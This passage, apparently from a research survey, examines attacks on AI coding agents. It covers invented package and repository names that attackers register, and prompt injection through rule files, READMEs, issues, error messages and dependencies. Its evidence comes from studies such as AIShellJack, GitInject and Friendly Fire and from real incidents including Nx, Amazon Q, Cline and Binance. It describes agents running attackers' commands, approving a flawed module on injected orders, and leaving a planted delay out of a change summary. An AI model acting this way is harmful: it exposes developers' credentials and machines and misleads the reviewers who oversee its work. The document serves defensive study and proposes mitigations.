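The researchers tried this with LibrePods, a popular project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. Its owner is `kavishdevar`, but five of six models named `librepods` as the owner in 76–87% of answers. The researchers registered that name and tested six coding tools, with 20 trials for each combination of tool, model and harmful action. The actions included running a script that collected secret keys and sending the attacker a summary of the user's conversation.

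The attack succeeded in 20–65% of trials. These four results show how the two stages contributed:

| Coding tool and model | Downloaded the attacker's project | Carried out the action after downloading | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |

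The overall rate is the product of the rates for the two stages. For Cursor CLI, it is

17/20 × 6/17 = 6/20 = 30%

Copilot Chat downloaded the attacker's project less than half as often as Cursor CLI, but its overall rate was slightly higher because it carried out the action every time it downloaded the project. The comparison is very uncertain, though, because six successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

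LibrePods was also a favourable target, because most of the models named the same unregistered owner. Across ten other recent projects, the models named an owner that an attacker could have registered in only 27% of their answers. Many of the other answers gave an existing account unrelated to the project.

### Skills for general assistants

General assistants such as OpenClaw, which can run commands and send messages for their users, made similar mistakes when installing skills from ClawHub, an online marketplace. Each skill has a display name and a separate identifier. Depending on the skill, the assistants either dropped a word from the name the user gave or made up an identifier from the display name. For the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, 38 of 40 requests led to the same unregistered identifier, and none led to the right one.

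The full attack succeeded in 40–100% of cases, depending on the assistant, model and action. Each combination had only ten trials, so even a 100% result is consistent with a true rate as low as 69%. The 40% came from OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, which read the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused.

These rates combine two tests. Spira and colleagues published harmless copies of real skills on ClawHub to see whether assistants would install them. They tested the malicious version only on their own machine, so they didn't test whether ClawHub would have blocked it. ClawHub told them that it scans skills and blocks malicious releases, but they cite a separate investigation that found 824 malicious skills there.

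### Why new projects are more exposed, and what a search changes

Spira and colleagues asked six models for the addresses of ten projects created in 2025 and five created between 2013 and 2018, putting each question to each model 100 times. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the older ones.

The likely reason is that a model can recall an address only if it learned it in training. Every project for which a model gave the correct address was older than that model's official training cutoff. But the old projects were also much more famous, each with over 180,000 stars on GitHub, while the recent ones had roughly 8,000 to 51,000. Fame could explain part of the gap, since more is written about famous projects. A project that has just become popular suits an attacker because many people want it and the models' training data contains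 little about it. Newer models will be able to recall the addresses of projects from 2025, but not of those that appear after their own training.

A web search usually gives an agent the project address it is missing. In experiments with Cursor CLI, the agent found the right project in 93.4% of the 939 runs in which it searched first, but got the address wrong in 99.1% of the 442 runs without a search.

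Agents don't always search, and small changes in wording can affect whether they do. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when the user asked it to "clone" a project, but in only 2% when the user asked it to print the command for cloning the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often when asked for the command (49%) than when asked to clone the project (21%). Searching failed about half the time for one project that shared its name with others.

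Spira and colleagues therefore recommend that coding tools require a search before every download, instead of leaving that choice to the model. This would address the cause of most of the errors they measured, but not the confusion between projects with the same name.

### What people have registered so far

The best-known real-world test began in early 2024, when Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The real tool is part of `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded a harmless, empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Durnas recounts that Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The test showed that people will install an invented package, but it didn't measure how many of them got the name directly from a model.

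The invented package name `react-codeshift` spread without an attacker. It first appeared in a batch of 47 agent skills that a model had written, and it reached 237 repositories through copying. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026. The package then got a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the skills.

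The leading suspected attack involves `unused-imports`, an npm package with a name similar to the legitimate `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, describes it as installing a program that steals access tokens. Koi Security, which reported the package in October 2025, linked it to a campaign of 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The packages' own code only printed a greeting, but each package listed another component, hosted outside npm, that npm downloaded and ran during installation.

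Koi Security says the PhantomRaven campaign's package names exploited AI hallucinations, but it does not report how often models suggested them. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they say some of its later names relied on developers leaving the prefix off a real package's name, a mistake people can make without a model. Other names imitated a company's private packages, a tactic that predates slopsquatting.

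In early February, `unused-imports` was still getting 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests these could come from AI recommendations, outdated documentation or projects that already depended on it, and acknowledges that the attacker's intentions can't be proved.

Even the campaign's malicious purpose is disputed. Misal and Raj report that no passwords or keys appear to have been taken, and that the campaign's author told them in March 2026 that the aim was to show companies their weaknesses. But the code secretly collected email addresses and details of developers' computers, the packages didn't identify themselves as research, and the author used many accounts. The evidence establishes that `unused-imports` was a harmful package, but not that its author chose the name because models invent it.

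Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names from the April test, or about 1%, had been registered by November. One of them had contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders.

Because of a mistake by Churilov, the list of 104 names that all five models invented was publicly available for about six months. Only one of those names was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The comparison could have detected only a very large effect of publication, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

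The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malicious packages. The models may have learned these names while the packages still existed, so this doesn't show that the attackers used models to choose them. None of these cases shows both that an attacker chose a name because models invent it and that someone installed the malicious package because of a model's advice.

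### Registry checks, reserved names and verified owners

Checking that a package exists before installing it does little against slopsquatting. If nobody has registered the invented name, the install command fails anyway, and once an attacker registers it, the package passes the check. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the invented names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. They caught these with a classifier that uses details of the name and the package's registry record. An existence check can also raise false alarms if it looks up the names in `import` lines, because a package's import name may differ from its registered name.

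Registries can block the most dangerous names. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, but it told Churilov that an attacker could still register 41 of the names on the original list. On npm, a company can own a prefix, so nobody else can publish a package whose name starts with it. When npm removes malware, it can also put a placeholder under the name to keep another attacker from taking it.

Reserving all 104 shared names would have covered 42% of the cases in Churilov's test where a model invented a name. Covering the rest would be much harder, because they were spread over more than 2,000 names and other questions would produce new ones. Rules against names that closely resemble existing packages could also help. Of the 104 names, 54 were only one character away from a registered name, though Durnas argues that npm's rules of this kind don't catch invented names. Stricter rules would also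 block many honest developers, because PyPI alone has about 857,000 names in use.

Spira and colleagues propose that GitHub prevent different owners from using the same project name. This would prevent HalluSquatting but disrupt the normal practice of copying a project to one's own account to work on it. They also suggest reserving the wrong addresses that models are likely to produce and redirecting them to the real project, which would be less disruptive.

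GitHub replied that creating projects under available names is expected behaviour and not a vulnerability in its site. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said the report fell outside their bug bounty programmes, and Google filed a bug with the responsible team. ClawHub said it was considering reserving risky names and requiring assistants to look up a skill before installing it.

Until such changes arrive, the most useful check is to see who published the package or project. Durnas recommends looking at the publisher and the registration date, and warns that download counts are unreliable because malicious packages get downloads too. For a GitHub project, a user can compare the owner with the link on the project's official website. A coding agent could show these details whenever it asks for permission to install something. The name `unused-imports` alone gives the user little reason to refuse,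 but the user might refuse after seeing an unknown publisher and a registration date from last week.

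## Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

In the last step of HalluSquatting, a coding agent reads the files of a project it should never have downloaded and obeys an instruction in them. An agent can also obey instructions in a project that the user chose deliberately. A command that sends the developer's passwords to an attacker does its damage before anyone reads it.

### From text to a command

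Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a project's failing tests. The harness and the model repeat four steps until the work is finished:

1. The harness assembles the context from its standing instructions, the request, descriptions of the available tools, any rule files in the project, and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context and writes the next action, which is often a tool call to open a file or run a command.
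3. The harness checks the call against its settings, then runs it, blocks it or asks the developer.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and returns to step 2.

If oₜ is the text by outsiders that comes back at step t, the untrusted context U at the next step is

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ ∪ oₜ

The text the model reads at one step also affects which action it requests next. For example, a README file, which introduces a project, may mention a setup script. The model may then open the script, run it, and act on the resulting error message. An attacker can therefore spread an attack over several files, none of which looks alarming by itself.

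The check in step 3 is the last chance to stop a harmful command. But developers who have to approve every command must stay at the screen. Liu, Zhao and colleagues note in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) that developers can let the harness approve commands automatically, and do so to work faster.

### Where outsiders' text gets in

| Text | Who may have written it | When the agent reads it |
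|---|---|---|
| Rule files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` | Project members, the author of a template, or a stranger proposing a change | At the start, as instructions |
| README files and code comments | Anyone who has contributed to the project | While exploring the project |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests | On a public project, anyone | When it deals with them |
| Error messages | The author of the program that failed | After running the program |
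| Tool descriptions | Whoever provides the tool | Whenever the tool is available |
| Dependencies, the outside packages a project uses | Strangers, in most cases | While inspecting them, or after their code has changed other files |

Rule files are especially useful to an attacker because the harness presents them to the model as the project's own instructions. But Liu and colleagues list published flaws involving many kinds of text. In Windsurf, a coding editor, an instruction in a file's name could make the agent leak data. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, a web page could lead the agent to run commands without approval. In GitHub Copilot, an instruction hidden in source code could make the agent turn on automatic approval in the editor's settings, which removed the check in step 3.

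Some of these flaws did not require the model to make a mistake. A poisoned configuration file could make Claude Code run an attacker's code before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. Vendors can fix such a flaw like any other bug, but it is harder to stop an agent from running a command it reads in a legitimate file.

### AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often coding agents run an attacker's commands, using a test system called AIShellJack. The system attacks agents through rule files, which developers often copy from public collections. The researchers took five rule files from a collection with more than 33,000 GitHub stars and paired each with a popular public project. The projects were written in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python and C++, and had 1,400 to 10,000 lines of code.

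The researchers based their payloads on a library of small tests that companies use to check whether their security software detects intruders. Each test follows a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The 314 payloads covered 70 techniques, including listing a computer's settings, searching for stored passwords and creating new user accounts. For each test, the researchers added one instruction to a rule file. They removed words such as "steal" and presented the task as a routine step in the project. Most instructions described an aim and left the agent to work out the command.

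They tested mid-2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot, both set to run commands without asking. Only Cursor's Auto mode, in which Cursor picks the model, ran on all five projects. The other combinations ran on the TypeScript project alone:

| Editor and model | Projects | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 5 | 66.9–84.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 69.1% |
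| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 41.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor.) The headline range of 41% to 84% is therefore weak evidence of how Copilot would do on other projects. The harness clearly made a large difference, though, so a rate measured in one harness is a poor guide to the same model in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed more of the attacker's instructions than Claude Sonnet 4 in Cursor but fewer in Copilot, where it often ran only the ordinary commands the task needed.

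The agents also adapted when a first attempt went badly. When the agents were instructed to look for stored cloud passwords, Cursor's agent first searched the whole computer, then only the users' folders, and then listed the contents of the folder it was looking for. Whoever wrote an ordinary malicious script would have had to plan for each of these steps.

### What counted as success

AIShellJack decided whether an attack had worked by comparing the commands the agent ran with the one the researchers expected. It split the expected command into words and symbols and calculated

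r = matching parts / all parts of the expected command

An attack counted as successful if r was at least 0.2, which meant two matches for an expected command with ten parts. It also counted if the agent ran even one matching part, unless that part was only preparation, such as creating a folder. The program accepted substitutes as matches, such as one download tool for another.

This rule agreed well with human judgement, although it sounds too generous. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results and found the automatic verdict right in 99.1% of them. Of the successful attacks they checked, 89.6% had carried out the whole intended action. If that share held across all the results, the rate of complete success would range from about 37% to 75%.

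Not every completed action was harmful. In Cursor's Auto mode, payloads that gather information about the computer succeeded 91.1% of the time on average, and payloads that send data out succeeded 55.6% of the time. An intruder may start by listing the computer's settings, but this does no damage by itself, and developers do it too. The 55.6% figure is much less certain because it is based on only nine payloads.

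The agents found and obeyed the rule file even when the user's request did not mention the rules. The standard request told the agent to reorganise the project according to the rule file, and 15 of 20 attacks succeeded. The researchers tried 20 of the payloads with requests that did not mention the rules, including one to rewrite the README, and 18 or 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded. The objection to the experiment by Munir and colleagues, that following the insecure comment was part of the user's request, therefore does not apply to these attacks.

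How the instruction was presented mattered far more than what the user had requested. When the researchers removed the framing that made the command look compulsory, it succeeded at most once in 20 attempts. The agents of 2025 therefore had some resistance to stray instructions, but an attacker could overcome it simply by wording the command as a workplace requirement.

Forbidding the agent to run commands would not have solved the problem either. In a further test on one Python project, the researchers changed the instruction to make the agent write the command into a program file. The agent's code contained the malicious material in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%). A developer who later ran that program would have run the attacker's command too.

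### Agents that review strangers' code automatically

A developer using Cursor can watch the agent work, but an agent in a build pipeline may run with nobody watching. Software teams use these pipelines to build and test each proposed change automatically, and many have added an agent to review it. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 pipeline files that refer to Anthropic's agent for this job, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

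The reviewing agent reads whatever a stranger submits, and it holds a token, a kind of temporary password, that lets it act on the project. GitInject tests how a stranger could exploit this. It creates a temporary project on GitHub, submits a malicious contribution, lets the real pipeline run, and examines the result. The researchers ran 11 attacks five times each on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They tested only pipelines that start the agent without a project member's approval.

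Running real pipelines was important because simulations can miss attacks that work. In one attack, the agent reveals the project's token, which GitHub's standard download step had saved in a file on the machine. A simulated pipeline has no such file, so the attack appears to fail. The researchers compared three existing simulators with 69 real attempts, of which 14 had succeeded. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of the 14, and the other two missed all of them. A company that relied on these simulators would have been badly misled, though they weren't designed to test pipelines.

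The attacker could put an instruction in the text of a pull request or issue, or include a rule file among the proposed changes. The second method works because the pipeline downloads the proposed version of the project and the harness loads its rule file before anyone has accepted the change. The model then receives the attacker's text as if the project's owner had written it.

| Model | Attacks that worked through the text of a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked through a rule file |
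|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

These figures exclude an attack that runs up the project's AI bill, which worked against all four companies' agents. Both rule-file attacks worked on seven of the nine models, although most of them resisted instructions in a pull request. An instruction to Google's agent to reveal a secret key failed every time in the text of a pull request but worked five times out of five in a rule file.

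The rule-file attack also worked outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues tried two such attacks on Anthropic's agent in GitLab, another code-hosting site, and on a pull-request agent at Hugging Face, and both attacks succeeded in every run. At Hugging Face, an instruction to reveal the token also worked when placed in the text of the pull request, though this had failed on GitHub and GitLab.

### An approval that the attacker arranged

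In the other rule-file attack, the stranger's pull request added a security module instead of running a command. The module checked secret tokens from visitors' browsers using a comparison that can stop at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures the response times precisely enough may be able to work out a token one character at a time. A comment beside the comparison falsely described it as safe against such measurement.

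The pull request also contained a rule file with instructions not to raise comparisons of this kind, on the grounds that a separate security team handled them. In its review, Claude said that the module compared tokens appropriately, and it criticised only matters unrelated to security. Without the rule file, Claude pointed out the flaw. The experiment with insecure TODO comments had no such control.

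False approval is harder to prevent than theft. Configuring the download step not to save the project's token blocked three of nine attacks and did not disrupt any of the five ordinary reviews tested. It did not stop attacks on the agent's judgement, which lead the agent to leave a warning out of its review. Those attacks cause harm only if a project member or another program acts on the review, whereas an attacker can use a stolen token immediately.

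### What resistance in newer models is worth

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, since both rule-file attacks succeeded against older models from the same companies. But an attack that fails in all five runs could still have a success rate as high as 43%, and each model faced only two attacks of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve on its predecessors against these attacks.

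Codex with GPT-5.4 still followed planted instructions in nearly a quarter of the *AutoRedClaw* cases, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker. Publishing a poisoned file costs almost nothing, and if 1,000 agents read it and 1% follow its instructions, ten developers lose control of their computers.

In three demonstrations published in 2026, researchers attacked individual products but did not try to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Each demonstration concerns a different safeguard that a developer might rely on: reading the project's code, letting a program approve commands, or reading the agent's summary of its work.

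### A payload that was not in the project

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, attacked Claude Code for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. The victim downloads an unfamiliar project and asks the agent to get it running. The attack then goes through these stages:

1. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to use the program.
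2. The program stops with an error message, which says that the user must first run a setup command.
3. The agent runs that command, as it would for many honest projects.
4. The setup script looks up a text record in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, and runs the record's contents as a command.
5. This command gives the attacker a remote connection to the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions.

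The developer sees two lines of output, one reporting that the program is starting and one that it is ready. Meanwhile, the attacker can read any keys and passwords the developer's account can access, and can install something that lets them reconnect later.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that the project contained no malicious code, which is true of the final command because the attacker kept it in the directory record. The attacker could leave the record harmless while people inspected the project, then change it without leaving a trace in the project's history. But the project did contain a line that runs whatever an outside server sends back. A careful reader would have found that line suspicious, and a scanner could have a rule for it, so the claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack is too strong.

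A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have run the script. The agent just did so quickly, without asking why a setup script needed a command from the internet. Separating instructions from data might not have helped, because the user had asked for a working program and the error message correctly described how to get one.

The account describes a successful attack but does not give the number of attempts, the model Claude Code was using, or any response from Anthropic. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how often an agent would read the script and refuse.

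### A security review that ran the attacker's program

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published Friendly Fire, an attack in which an agent's check of an unfamiliar project causes the infection it was meant to prevent. Checking a project before running it is the obvious precaution after 0DIN's demonstration, and many companies now give this job to an agent.

The researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, started with a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map. They added a script that appeared to run well-known security tools but also started a hidden malicious program. They put harmless source code with a matching name beside the program, so that the program looked like a compiled version of it. They also added a note to the README recommending the script as a routine security check.

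They then asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent read the note, inspected the script and the program, concluded that they were safe, and ran them. Nothing in geopy's own code used the malicious program, so it would not have run if the agent had only read the files.

Both products had a safeguard for this situation. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review use an AI classifier to judge commands, so the developer has to review only those that look risky. The companies present these modes as a safer alternative to letting an agent run any command. The modes were optional in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), and the attack worked only if one of them was switched on. Running a security script during a security review looked like part of the task, so the developer was never asked about it.

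Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the real geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway, so better detection alone would not have protected the user.

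Resistance to orders that look malicious evidently does not carry over to suggestions that look useful. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to follow a stranger's rule files in GitInject, which contained orders that conflicted with the agent's job, such as publishing a secret. Its successor ran a stranger's program when the note in geopy's README made doing so seem helpful for the job. Claude Code also stopped a much cruder attack that AI Now describes, in which the maintainer of a testing tool had planted an instruction to delete the user's tests.

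AI Now concludes that model developers cannot fix this weakness, because models cannot reliably tell untrusted data from instructions. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Even a model that treated the README purely as information might have run the project's own security check after reading that it existed. The mistake was to run an unknown program on a computer that mattered. A model could learn to avoid that mistake more often, but all four models failed, which suggests that developers had not yet achieved this by July 2026.

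Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that training will not remove the weakness but disagrees that this makes agents unsuitable for defence. Mahammadli attributes the danger to letting a single process read untrusted text, run commands and access a sensitive computer. AI Now also warns against that combination in its main recommendation, but goes further by discouraging reliance on a person to approve each command, because tired or inexperienced people will approve bad ones. It also doubts that a sandbox would be enough, though its attack did not try to escape from one.

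Milanov and Khlaaf say they successfully repeated the attack numerous times but give no count. They informed both companies, even though the companies' policies for reporting security flaws do not cover attacks like this one. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that neither company had answered its request for comment by publication.

### A change that the summary left out

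NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that corrupts both an agent's code and its report of what it did, so the report may not reveal the harm. NVIDIA published the work on 20 April 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), but its security team had reported the problem to OpenAI in July 2025, so the experiment concerns Codex as it was then.

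The test project was a tiny Go program that printed a greeting. It depended on a library that NVIDIA's team had made malicious. When the library ran, it checked for a setting that exists only in Codex's environment. On an ordinary computer it did nothing unusual, so a developer testing it there would have seen no problem. Inside Codex, it wrote a new `AGENTS.md` file into the project.

The user asked Codex to change the wording of the greeting. The new rule file contained instructions to ignore the request, add a five-minute delay to the start of the program, and leave the delay out of every summary and description. Codex added the delay, along with a code comment telling any AI that summarised the change not to mention it. The pull request summary described only what the user had asked for.

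The five-minute delay stood in for something more harmful. The user would have noticed this attack the first time they ran the program, because the modified version that NVIDIA published left the greeting unchanged and made them wait. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would let the agent do the requested work and add a subtle vulnerability to it.

OpenAI replied in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond what a compromised dependency already poses, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. A malicious library can already run code wherever the developer builds the program and wherever customers use it. It could steal data or delay the program without an agent's help. The same objection applied to INSEC's malicious plug-in.

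An attacker's library can hide a malicious change better by getting a coding agent to make it than by editing the project's files directly. To edit the files itself, the library would have to produce a change that suits each project, and the developer might wonder where the change came from. An agent can fit the change to the surrounding code and submit it as its own work, with a summary that gives the reviewer no reason to look closely. The altered code also remains after the developer removes the library.

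During the exchange, OpenAI asked how visible the change was. A pull request shows every altered line, so a person who read this one would have seen the delay. NVIDIA answered that manual review has its limits. Human review declined at the software company that doubled its output with AI, which gives that answer some support. Reviewers with too little time are likely to rely on the summary, and an AI reviewer may read the comment telling it to keep quiet.

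OpenAI's argument also holds only if the attacker has compromised a dependency. In GitInject's pipelines, a stranger could give Codex an `AGENTS.md` file just by opening a pull request, without first running any code on the project's computers. Codex with GPT-5 followed such a file in both attacks. With GPT-5.4, it didn't follow the file in either attack, although the pipeline still loaded it as the project's own instructions.

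## Attacks and misuse recorded outside the laboratory

In the best-known incidents, it is often unclear how much a language model contributed to the damage. Researchers who attack their own agent can read every command it ran, but investigators of a real attack may have only the attacker's code and a list of what is missing. A stolen password also looks the same whether a model or an ordinary script found it.

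### Amazon Q and a prompt to wipe the computer

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, a hacker used an access token to add code to the extension's public source files. Amazon's release process automatically included the added code in version 1.84.0, as Amazon's cloud division explained in a security bulletin (AWS, 2025).

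According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the new code was meant to start Q's command-line agent with a prompt to produce commands that would wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. The code did not delete anything by itself. The agent would have received the prompt as a message from its user.

AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had kept it from running, so the case doesn't show whether Q would have followed the instructions. AWS had an interest in playing down the harm, but the hacker had made the change in public source files, where outsiders could also check for the error. An Amazon spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the attack had not affected any customer's resources.

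The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). Someone who mainly wanted to destroy files could have added ordinary deletion commands, which don't depend on a model following a prompt. The most important failure was in the release process, which sent a stranger's code to Amazon's users. Based on dates reported by Tom's Hardware, the prompt stayed in the source files for five days.

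### Nx and the agents already on the victim's computer

Attackers did reach real victims the next month, when they published malicious versions of Nx on npm on 26 August 2025. Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects, has 4.6 million downloads a week, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. Digitpatrox reports that the attackers got in through a flawed automatic workflow in Nx's GitHub project. The malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity.

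Installing one of these versions also ran a hidden script that collected access tokens for GitHub and npm, server login keys, and cryptocurrency wallets. kfchou's *s1ngularity* describes how the script then posted them in a new public project under the victim's own GitHub account, where anyone could read them.

The script also checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. Snyk, another security company, explains that if the script found one of these agents, it tried to start it with permission checks switched off and a prompt to search the computer for sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites a researcher, McCarty, who compares this to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on a computer.

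An agent can adapt its search as it goes, unlike an ordinary script, and Cursor's agent did so in the AIShellJack experiment. The request may also look harmless, because developers have legitimate reasons to ask where a project keeps its settings and keys.

It is much less clear how well this worked. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) says only that the malware "attempted" to use the agents. The script could steal tokens and keys without them, so the size of the theft doesn't show how much the agents helped. Digitpatrox reports 2,180 affected GitHub accounts, and Okta reports thousands of stolen credentials. According to kfchou, attackers used stolen tokens in a second wave to make victims' private projects public.

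The attempt to steer the models is well documented, because several companies examined the malware and found the prompt in it. Kurmi calls it the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way, while Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first. But estimating the harm the models did would require records of what the agents found on each computer, and what the same script would have missed without them.

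### Cline and the title of a bug report

In the Cline case, the attacker may have used a model to get into the software's supply chain, instead of using one on victims' computers. Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its developers had set up Claude Code to sort incoming issues, which anyone with a GitHub account can post. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, found that a stranger could exploit this arrangement between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026:

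1. The stranger posts an issue with an instruction in its title. The pipeline puts the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows the instruction and runs a command, which the pipeline allows it to do.
3. The command tampers with a cache, a store of files that Cline's pipelines share to save time.
4. The pipeline that publishes Cline's nightly test versions later loads the tampered files, and the stranger's code copies its publishing tokens.

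The pipeline that read the issues didn't need to publish software, but it shared a cache with pipelines that did. The tokens for publishing test versions could also publish the normal version, so an outsider who stole them could have sent malware to everyone who installed an update.

Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, explains that an issue's title could be written to look like an error message with a fix for Claude to apply first. He writes that this could make Claude run any command. Claude's permissions allowed this, but success also depended on the model, and the Claude models in the GitInject experiments resisted such instructions. But an attacker could open many issues and needed only one to work.

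On 17 February, eight days after the flaw stopped being exploitable, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), this person used a compromised publishing token and made only one change, adding a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate assistant that Cline's users had not asked for.

The tainted version of the Cline CLI was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Particle's *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions. The known damage was mild given what the attacker could have installed.

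Whether the attacker manipulated a model is the least certain part of the incident. The flaw Khan reported is the most likely route because it exposed the kind of token the attacker later used. A token stolen before 9 February would still have worked on 17 February if nobody had cancelled it. This evidence is circumstantial, whereas direct evidence would be the malicious issue and a log of the commands Claude ran after reading it.

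### The Binance theft

Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that holds and trades digital currencies for its customers. On 29 October 2026 it lost about $6.34 billion in what was probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Binance published an incident report on X five days later. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives the fullest summary:

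1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets went looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team.
2. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and invited another engineer to interviews for a job at an invented company. The engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer, and malware hidden in the test took over.
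3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control over two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June.
4. On 29 October, they used credentials stolen from that engineer to log in to the other's computer. From there they ran a script that misused the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves took 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in the first four minutes. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies involvement.

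The third step involved the AI tool. Binance's report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques but, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes, doesn't say what the tool was or how it gave them control of the laptops. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers exploited a flaw in the tool, but the statements it quotes from Binance don't mention one.

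At least four explanations fit the public information. The attackers may have used the tool through the second engineer's account and asked it to do things the engineer was allowed to do. They may have planted text for it to read, as in an indirect prompt injection. They may have exploited an ordinary software bug in it. Or they may have replaced it with a malicious copy, as they did with another program on the same computer. The last two would not require manipulating a model's output, so the theft can't yet count as a confirmed example of such manipulation.

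Binance has rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026). This could mean that the AI tool used in the attack had too much access, but the repairs don't settle that question, because Binance also says it rebuilt or replaced every system that the attackers touched.

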